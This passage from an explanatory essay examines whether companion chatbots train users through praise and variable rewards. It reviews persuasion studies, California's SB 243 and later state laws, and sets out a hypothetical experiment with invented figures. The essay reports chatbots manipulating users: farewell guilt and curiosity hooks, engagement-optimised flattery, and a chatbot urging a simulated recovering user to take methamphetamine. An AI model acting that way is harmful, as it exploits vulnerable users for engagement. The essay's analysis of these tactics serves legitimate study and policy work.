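The farewell studies show a similar mismatch. The two most common tactics in the audit, complaining that the user was leaving too soon and implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, kept people chatting for the shortest time in the experiment. If companies had tuned these replies to prolong conversations, the hint, which kept people chatting longer, should have been more common.

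Indian participants were more likely than participants from the other countries to commit money in the policy and health studies, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. These comparisons combine all three conditions, including the cards, so they don't show that Indian participants were easier for a chatbot to manipulate.

Each test took place in one session, and participants made their decisions shortly after the conversation. Gemini also promoted its side whatever the participant did, so the design didn't make a reward depend on any particular action. The evaluation can show that a conversation influenced a decision, but not that consequences trained anyone to behave differently next time.

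### Beliefs that last for months

Some persuasion studies do contact participants again. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with GPT-4o, and 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect on their opinions remained a month later.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed people for longer. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations, some with AI models and others with human persuaders such as champion debaters and professional canvassers. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy, and 2,782 people rated the same issues again five to ten months later. Among these people, AI had initially shifted opinions by 12.9 points out of 100 and humans by 7.3, compared with a non-political chat. At the follow-up,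 the effect was 1.9 points for AI and 0.4 for humans, and only the AI effect was still statistically detectable.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people donated to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, but the effect was no longer detectable when people received another £1 about four and a half months later.

A much smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), found no such fading after two weeks. It had about 50 participants, and its follow-up result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043).

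Even a belief that lasted for years wouldn't be evidence of reinforcement. Someone who hears that the library now closes at four may remember it for months, even though nobody rewarded her for believing it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. This suggests that information, or the appearance of it, changed people's minds.

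The later fading of an opinion isn't extinction either, because no reward has stopped. People may simply forget the arguments or hear better ones.

A change in belief also does not reliably indicate a change in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points, but their effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behaviour.

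Beliefs about the chatbot itself are more directly relevant to reinforcement. If a companion convinces the woman that nobody else understands her, she may return the next night expecting to feel understood, and what happens then could reinforce her visits.

### Adding rewards and repetition

Researchers can already run repeated sessions. *Talk2AI* (2026) had people discuss the same topic with the same model over four weeks and measured persuasion after each session. This can help show whether influence builds up, which Hackenburg and colleagues name as an open question. A test of reinforcement would also need to vary which actions bring a reward, record what people do and what follows, and then remove the reward.

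To test farewell messages, researchers could run a month-long experiment in which people were free to leave at any time. One group's chatbot would respond to a goodbye by hinting at a story, then tell it only to people who stayed. A second group's chatbot would put the story in the same message as the hint, so nobody had to stay for it. A third group's chatbot would simply say goodbye.

Suppose people in the first group hear a good story on 80 per cent of the nights they stay and never when they leave. Their ΔP for staying is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. People in the second group hear one on 80 per cent of nights whether they stay or leave, so their ΔP is zero. In the final week, everyone would get a plain goodbye. If the first group still lingered longer than the second, the stories had probably reinforced staying, and the difference should shrink as people discovered that no more stories were coming.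 The researchers would need to count return visits from everyone assigned to either group, including those who quit.

A manipulation test could reward users for taking the chatbot's advice. For several weeks, a chatbot could help people invest small sums, praising one group each time they followed its suggestions and a second group equally often but at random. It would then stop praising anyone and mix some poor suggestions in with the good ones. If the first group followed more of the poor suggestions, they had probably learned from the praise to defer to the chatbot, and their losses would show how much this cost them. The researchers could repay those losses at the end.

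## California's proposed ban on variable rewards and how to test for them

For seven months in 2025, California's legislature considered a bill that would have restricted how companion chatbots reward their users. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill, SB 243, on 30 January. It would have required operators, the companies that offer these chatbots, to take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". In operant conditioning, these are called variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules. The same sentence of the bill also covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates".

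CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) reproduces all eight versions of the bill. In the first two, the reward clause protected only minors. Amendments on 28 March extended it to all users and limited the bill to companion chatbots. The clause remained in the bill when the Senate passed it 28 to 5 in June, and after further amendments on 3 July. Amendments on 4 September removed the clause. The Assembly passed the bill without it, 59 to 1, on 10 September, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October.

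As enacted, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires operators to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. They must also tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. No provision restricts rewards, praise or attempts to increase use.

It is unclear why the clause was removed. The legislature's analyses of the amended bill mention the loss of independent audits and new exemptions for some video games and smart speakers, but not the removal of the reward clause. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support because of the September amendments but didn't include this one in its list of the four worst changes. A week after the clause was removed, the Senate's final analysis still reprinted an objection to it.

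### Arguments for and against the clause

*SB 243* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April hearing, describes the clause as an attempt to address the addictive nature of conversations with companions. It quotes two supporters. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics compared unpredictable rewards from chatbots to the "variable reward" mechanisms of other digital products, which it said could lead to compulsive use. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of media, argued that companions are addictive because they are always available and give users their undivided attention.

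These arguments imply opposite reinforcement schedules. The pediatricians argue that unpredictable rewards hook people, while Common Sense Media argues that companions hook people by rewarding them every time. If Common Sense Media is right, a ban on unpredictable rewards would not address the main problem.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), written for a July hearing, gives an example of what the clause would prevent: a chatbot that sends "I miss you" to a user who has been away. The message may well bring people back, but it is an odd example of a reward because it arrives after the user has stopped using the app. If it reinforced anything, it would reinforce staying away. It is a prompt, like the hints and pleas in the farewell experiments.

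The committee's strongest evidence of harm from flattery was a chatbot that encouraged a recovering methamphetamine user called Pedro to take the drug. The example comes from Williams and colleagues' training experiment, in which the users were simulated, though the committee does not mention this. The example has no bearing on whether unpredictable rewards are worse than steady ones.

A coalition of trade groups led by TechNet opposed the bill, but didn't discuss the reward clause in the letter that the Assembly committee quotes. It objected that the definition of a companion chatbot would cover general-purpose assistants, and asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview meets "a user's social needs". It also argued that audits would be expensive and that private lawsuits, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation, would punish trivial mistakes. The committee answered that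 people form intense attachments to general-purpose chatbots, that a mock interview isn't normally a core relationship, and that companies would be evaluating themselves without outside audits.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, attacked the reward clause. It argued that a chatbot's replies are speech, so a court would uphold the restriction only if it served a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it. The group doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting what all adults could experience. That doubt was reasonable, whether or not a court would have accepted the constitutional argument, because legislators had reports of terrible individual cases but no experiment showing that unpredictable rewards had contributed to them.

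### Every fallible assistant rewards unpredictably

The bill defined artificial intelligence, operators and companion chatbots, but not rewards. If a useful answer counts as a reward, any assistant that sometimes fails gives rewards after an inconsistent number of actions.

Suppose an assistant repairs a spreadsheet formula on 80 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the last. The user gets a working formula on the first attempt in 80 per cent of cases, on the second in 16 per cent (0.2 × 0.8) and on the third in 3.2 per cent. Slot machines reward players on the same kind of schedule, and an assistant could avoid it only by always succeeding or always failing.

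The requirement to take only "reasonable steps" would have protected operators from the most absurd applications of the rule but left unclear which kinds of unpredictability they had to remove.

Reading the ban more narrowly, so that only praise and affection count as rewards, causes a different problem. The career chatbot that Nepal and colleagues audited praised people in about half its replies, in a pattern users could hardly have predicted. Its developers could have made the praise predictable by removing it or by having the chatbot praise every message. The second option would roughly double the praise users get for using the app. Because messages take so little effort to send, making the praise predictable might do little to offset the increase.

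The second half of the clause might have covered constant praise as a way of encouraging engagement. But it might also have covered a chatbot that encouraged a lonely man to phone his brother and come back the next day to say how it went.

### Washington, Oregon and California's second attempt

*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. Washington's and Oregon's laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and restrict how AI companions keep minors engaged.

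Washington's governor signed HB 2225 on 24 March (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026). The version that passed the House, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques" that operators must take reasonable measures to prohibit, including "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". It doesn't mention reinforcement schedules. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists the same eight techniques for the enacted law.

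The final text of Oregon's law, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), requires reasonable measures to stop a companion delivering "a system of rewards or affirmations" to a minor, "on a variable schedule or otherwise", in order to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time spent with it. The original bill banned such systems outright. The words "or otherwise" mean that the clause also covers steady praise, although Gluck's comparison could suggest that it doesn't, because it summarises the clause as covering "variable rewards or affirmations".

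Oregon's test is based on purpose instead of predictability, so it doesn't cover an assistant that simply fails one time in five, because those failures aren't meant to keep people talking. But purpose is hard to infer from a transcript. If a company used the method Chai described in 2023 on minors, choosing replies that a reward model predicted would prolong the conversation, its own documents would show the purpose. A court would still have to decide whether the chosen replies amounted to a system of rewards.

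Oregon's and Washington's laws also restrict the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues studied, such as feigned distress when a user tries to leave. The tactic that kept people longest in their experiment was hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say, which appeals to curiosity rather than guilt or sympathy. Oregon's rule on farewells might therefore not cover it, but Washington's might, because it also covers statements designed to discourage breaks.

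Padilla's SB 1119 became law in California on 10 September 2026, according to CalMatters (2026). It was part of a package that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The June version of the bill, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), required operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies to children. It defined replies as sycophantic if they validate a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", and as excessively so if they are likely to impair the user's autonomy or choices.

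The U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026) is the bill closest to California's abandoned clause. It would ban giving minors "points or similar rewards" at unpredictable intervals with the intent to increase engagement. This wording would probably exclude compliments as well as correct answers.

| Measure | Whom the provision protects | What it restricts | What someone would have to show |
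|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, July 2025 draft | All users | Unpredictable rewards, or encouraging more use | That the rewards were unpredictable, or that the chatbot encouraged use |
| SB 243, as enacted | – | No reward provision | – |
| Washington HB 2225 | Minors | Excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use | Excess and design |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Minors | Systems of rewards or affirmations, variable or not | A purpose of reinforcing behaviour or maximising time |
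| SB 1119, June 2026 draft | Children | Validation that serves engagement and impairs choice | A purpose or effect, and likely impairment |
| Federal bill, June 2026 | Minors with accounts | Points and similar rewards at unpredictable intervals | Unpredictability and intent |

None of these provisions requires proof that the rewards changed anyone's behaviour. That may be sensible, since legislators often act before the evidence is complete. But SB 1119 mentions an effect on engagement, which raises the question of whether rewards cause one, and the July 2025 draft of SB 243 would have required independent auditors to check compliance with its reward clause. Applying either provision would have required a way to measure the effects of rewards.

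### An illustrative test

The following experiment and all its results are invented for illustration. It tests whether praise trains people to confide in a chatbot. The behaviour measured is self-disclosure, which means sending a message that reveals something personal, such as a worry or a memory. Raters count the disclosures without knowing which group each user was in.

All participants start with a week of neutral replies as a baseline. Researchers then assign them at random to one of three assistants for three weeks, with the same number of sessions for everyone.

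1. The first assistant praises users when they disclose something.

2. The second gives yoked praise, so each user receives compliments at the same points in the conversation as a partner in the first group.

3. The third gives neutral replies.

The three assistants must be equally accurate. The simplest way to ensure this is to have one model write every answer, then add a sentence of praise where the design calls for it. The assistants will still make mistakes, so useful answers will arrive unpredictably, but this will happen equally in every group and so can't explain a difference between the groups.

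| Assistant | Disclosures per session at baseline | After three weeks | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for disclosure | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Yoked praise | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Neutral replies | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |

The rise of 2.0 in the first group has three parts:

contingency = 6.0 − 4.8 = 1.2

praise as such = 4.8 − 4.4 = 0.4

practice = 4.4 − 4.0 = 0.4

Practice includes anything else that changed over the three weeks, such as growing trust or a run of bad weather. Praise as such is the effect of receiving compliments regardless of what the person has just said, perhaps because they make the conversation more pleasant. Only the contingency part shows that people disclosed more because disclosure brought praise.

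A company that compared only the first and third assistants would find a difference of 1.6 and might attribute all of it to reinforcement, even though a quarter of it would be due to praise itself.

The number of people needed depends on how much individuals vary. If changes in disclosure have a standard deviation of 3, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 1.2 with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, each group needs

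2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 1.2² ≈ 98 people

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. Detecting the effect of praise itself requires nine times as many people, or about 882 in each group, because a difference of 0.4 is a third of the size.

With 98 people per group and exactly the results in the table, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.4 to 2.0 for the effect of contingency and from about −0.4 to 1.2 for the effect of praise itself. The experiment could therefore show that contingency mattered without establishing whether praise had any effect of its own.

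### A week without praise

In the fifth week, everyone gets the neutral assistant. The researchers need this week to tell a learned change from a momentary one. "Thank you for trusting me with that" compliments people and also invites them to say more. They might say more each time without learning anything that affects their next session.

If that is all that happened, the gap of 1.2 between the first two groups should vanish in the first session without praise. If people had learned to confide, the gap might be 0.9 in that session and shrink to 0.2 by the end of the week as they discovered that the praise had stopped. A gap that stayed at 1.2 would be harder to interpret, because people might not have noticed the change or might have found confiding a relief in itself.

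Losing the compliments may disappoint people and make them talk less. The yoked group helps control for this because it loses as many compliments as the first group. The neutral group loses none, so comparing it with the first group would mix the effects of extinction and disappointment.

After that week, the researchers could explain the experiment and ask people whether they were glad they had confided as much as they did, and whether they would want a commitment device that turned off the praise.

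### Church's objection to yoked controls

In 1964, the psychologist Russell Church pointed out that yoked controls can produce a difference between groups even when contingency has no effect. People differ in how strongly they respond to a reward. This responsiveness helps determine how many rewards a person in the contingent group gets, while a person in the yoked group gets a number that depends on the responsiveness of the person they are paired with.

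This could inflate the result. Suppose, for example, that praise teaches nobody anything, but each compliment prompts, on average, half an extra disclosure from responsive people and none from unresponsive people. Suppose also that half of each group is responsive and that everyone would make four disclosures per session without praise.

In the first group, every disclosure gets a compliment, including the extra ones. A responsive person therefore makes 4/(1 − 0.5) = 8 disclosures, while an unresponsive person makes 4. The group averages 6 disclosures and 6 compliments. In the yoked group, a responsive person receives 6 compliments on average and makes 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 disclosures. An unresponsive person still makes 4, so the yoked group averages 5.5 disclosures.

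The groups differ by 0.5 although nobody has learned anything, because the most responsive people in the first group also get the most praise, while in the yoked group praise and responsiveness are unrelated. Random praise has the same weakness, so Hoover and Deitchman's finding that random and yoked rewards gave equivalent results doesn't resolve the objection.

Fixing the number of compliments would reduce the problem. The assistant could give everyone three per session, after disclosures in one group and at random points in the other. Responsive people could then no longer receive more praise than others. In the example, both groups would average 4.75 disclosures. Some bias could remain, because people tend to confide when they are in the mood to talk, and a compliment may have more effect then.

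The week without praise also helps, because if compliments only prompt disclosures, the false difference of 0.5 should disappear as soon as the compliments stop. A gap that lasted into the next few sessions would be harder to explain this way, although praise could affect responsive people for longer, for example by making them fonder of the chatbot.

### Comparing variable and constant praise

The three-group experiment would show whether praise can reinforce disclosure, but not whether California was right to single out unpredictable rewards. Testing that requires two groups that earn praise for the same behaviour at the same average rate, one predictably and the other unpredictably. One assistant could praise every second disclosure, and the other could give each disclosure a 50% chance of praise. Church's objection would be weak here because both groups would earn their own praise.

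Praising every disclosure half as warmly would be a worse comparison because it would change the size of each reward as well as its predictability.

If the idea behind the clause is sound, people with the unpredictable assistant should disclose more, or keep disclosing for longer after the praise ends. But they may keep disclosing for longer because they take longer to notice that the praise has stopped. On the coin-toss schedule, any five disclosures in a row have about a 3 per cent chance (0.5⁵) of all going unpraised, whereas someone used to praise for every second disclosure would notice the change after two unpraised ones in a row. To check for this, researchers could tell everyone when the praise ends and see whether the difference remains.

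The Assembly committee's example needs a different version of the test. One group could receive "I miss you" at eight every evening, a second could receive the same number of messages at random times, and a third could receive none. Participants would be free to use the app or ignore it. Researchers would count return visits after the messages stopped, because earlier visits would mainly show how well the messages worked as prompts. The count would include everyone, even people who had deleted the app.

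If a study found no difference between variable and constant praise, that would suggest that a law about praise should address something other than its timing. Praise could still be harmful. Detecting a difference as small as 0.4 disclosures per session would again take about 882 people in each group.

### Ethical limits

Researchers would be trying to train people to reveal private information, so participants could end up worse off even if the experiment succeeded. Researchers could start with low-stakes disclosures, such as what someone cooked or a childhood holiday, and delete transcripts on request. But praise for describing a holiday might affect people differently from sympathy for describing a divorce, so this safer test may be less informative about companions.

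With yoked praise, a compliment could follow a message about self-harm. Whenever someone seemed to be in danger, the assistant would need to drop the experimental rules and direct them to help, whichever group they were in. The researchers would have to report how often the assistant did this, since it would probably do so more often with people who disclosed more.

Researchers can't tell participants exactly what earns praise before the study starts, because knowing might itself lead them to disclose more. Participants can instead agree in advance to use an assistant whose tone may change, learn the full purpose afterwards, and then decide whether to withdraw their data. This kind of consent is harder to justify for children and for people who already depend on a companion, who might also suffer most from a week of neutral replies. Yet Washington's and Oregon's provisions on praise and rewards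 are meant to protect minors, and evidence from contented adults may not apply well to them.
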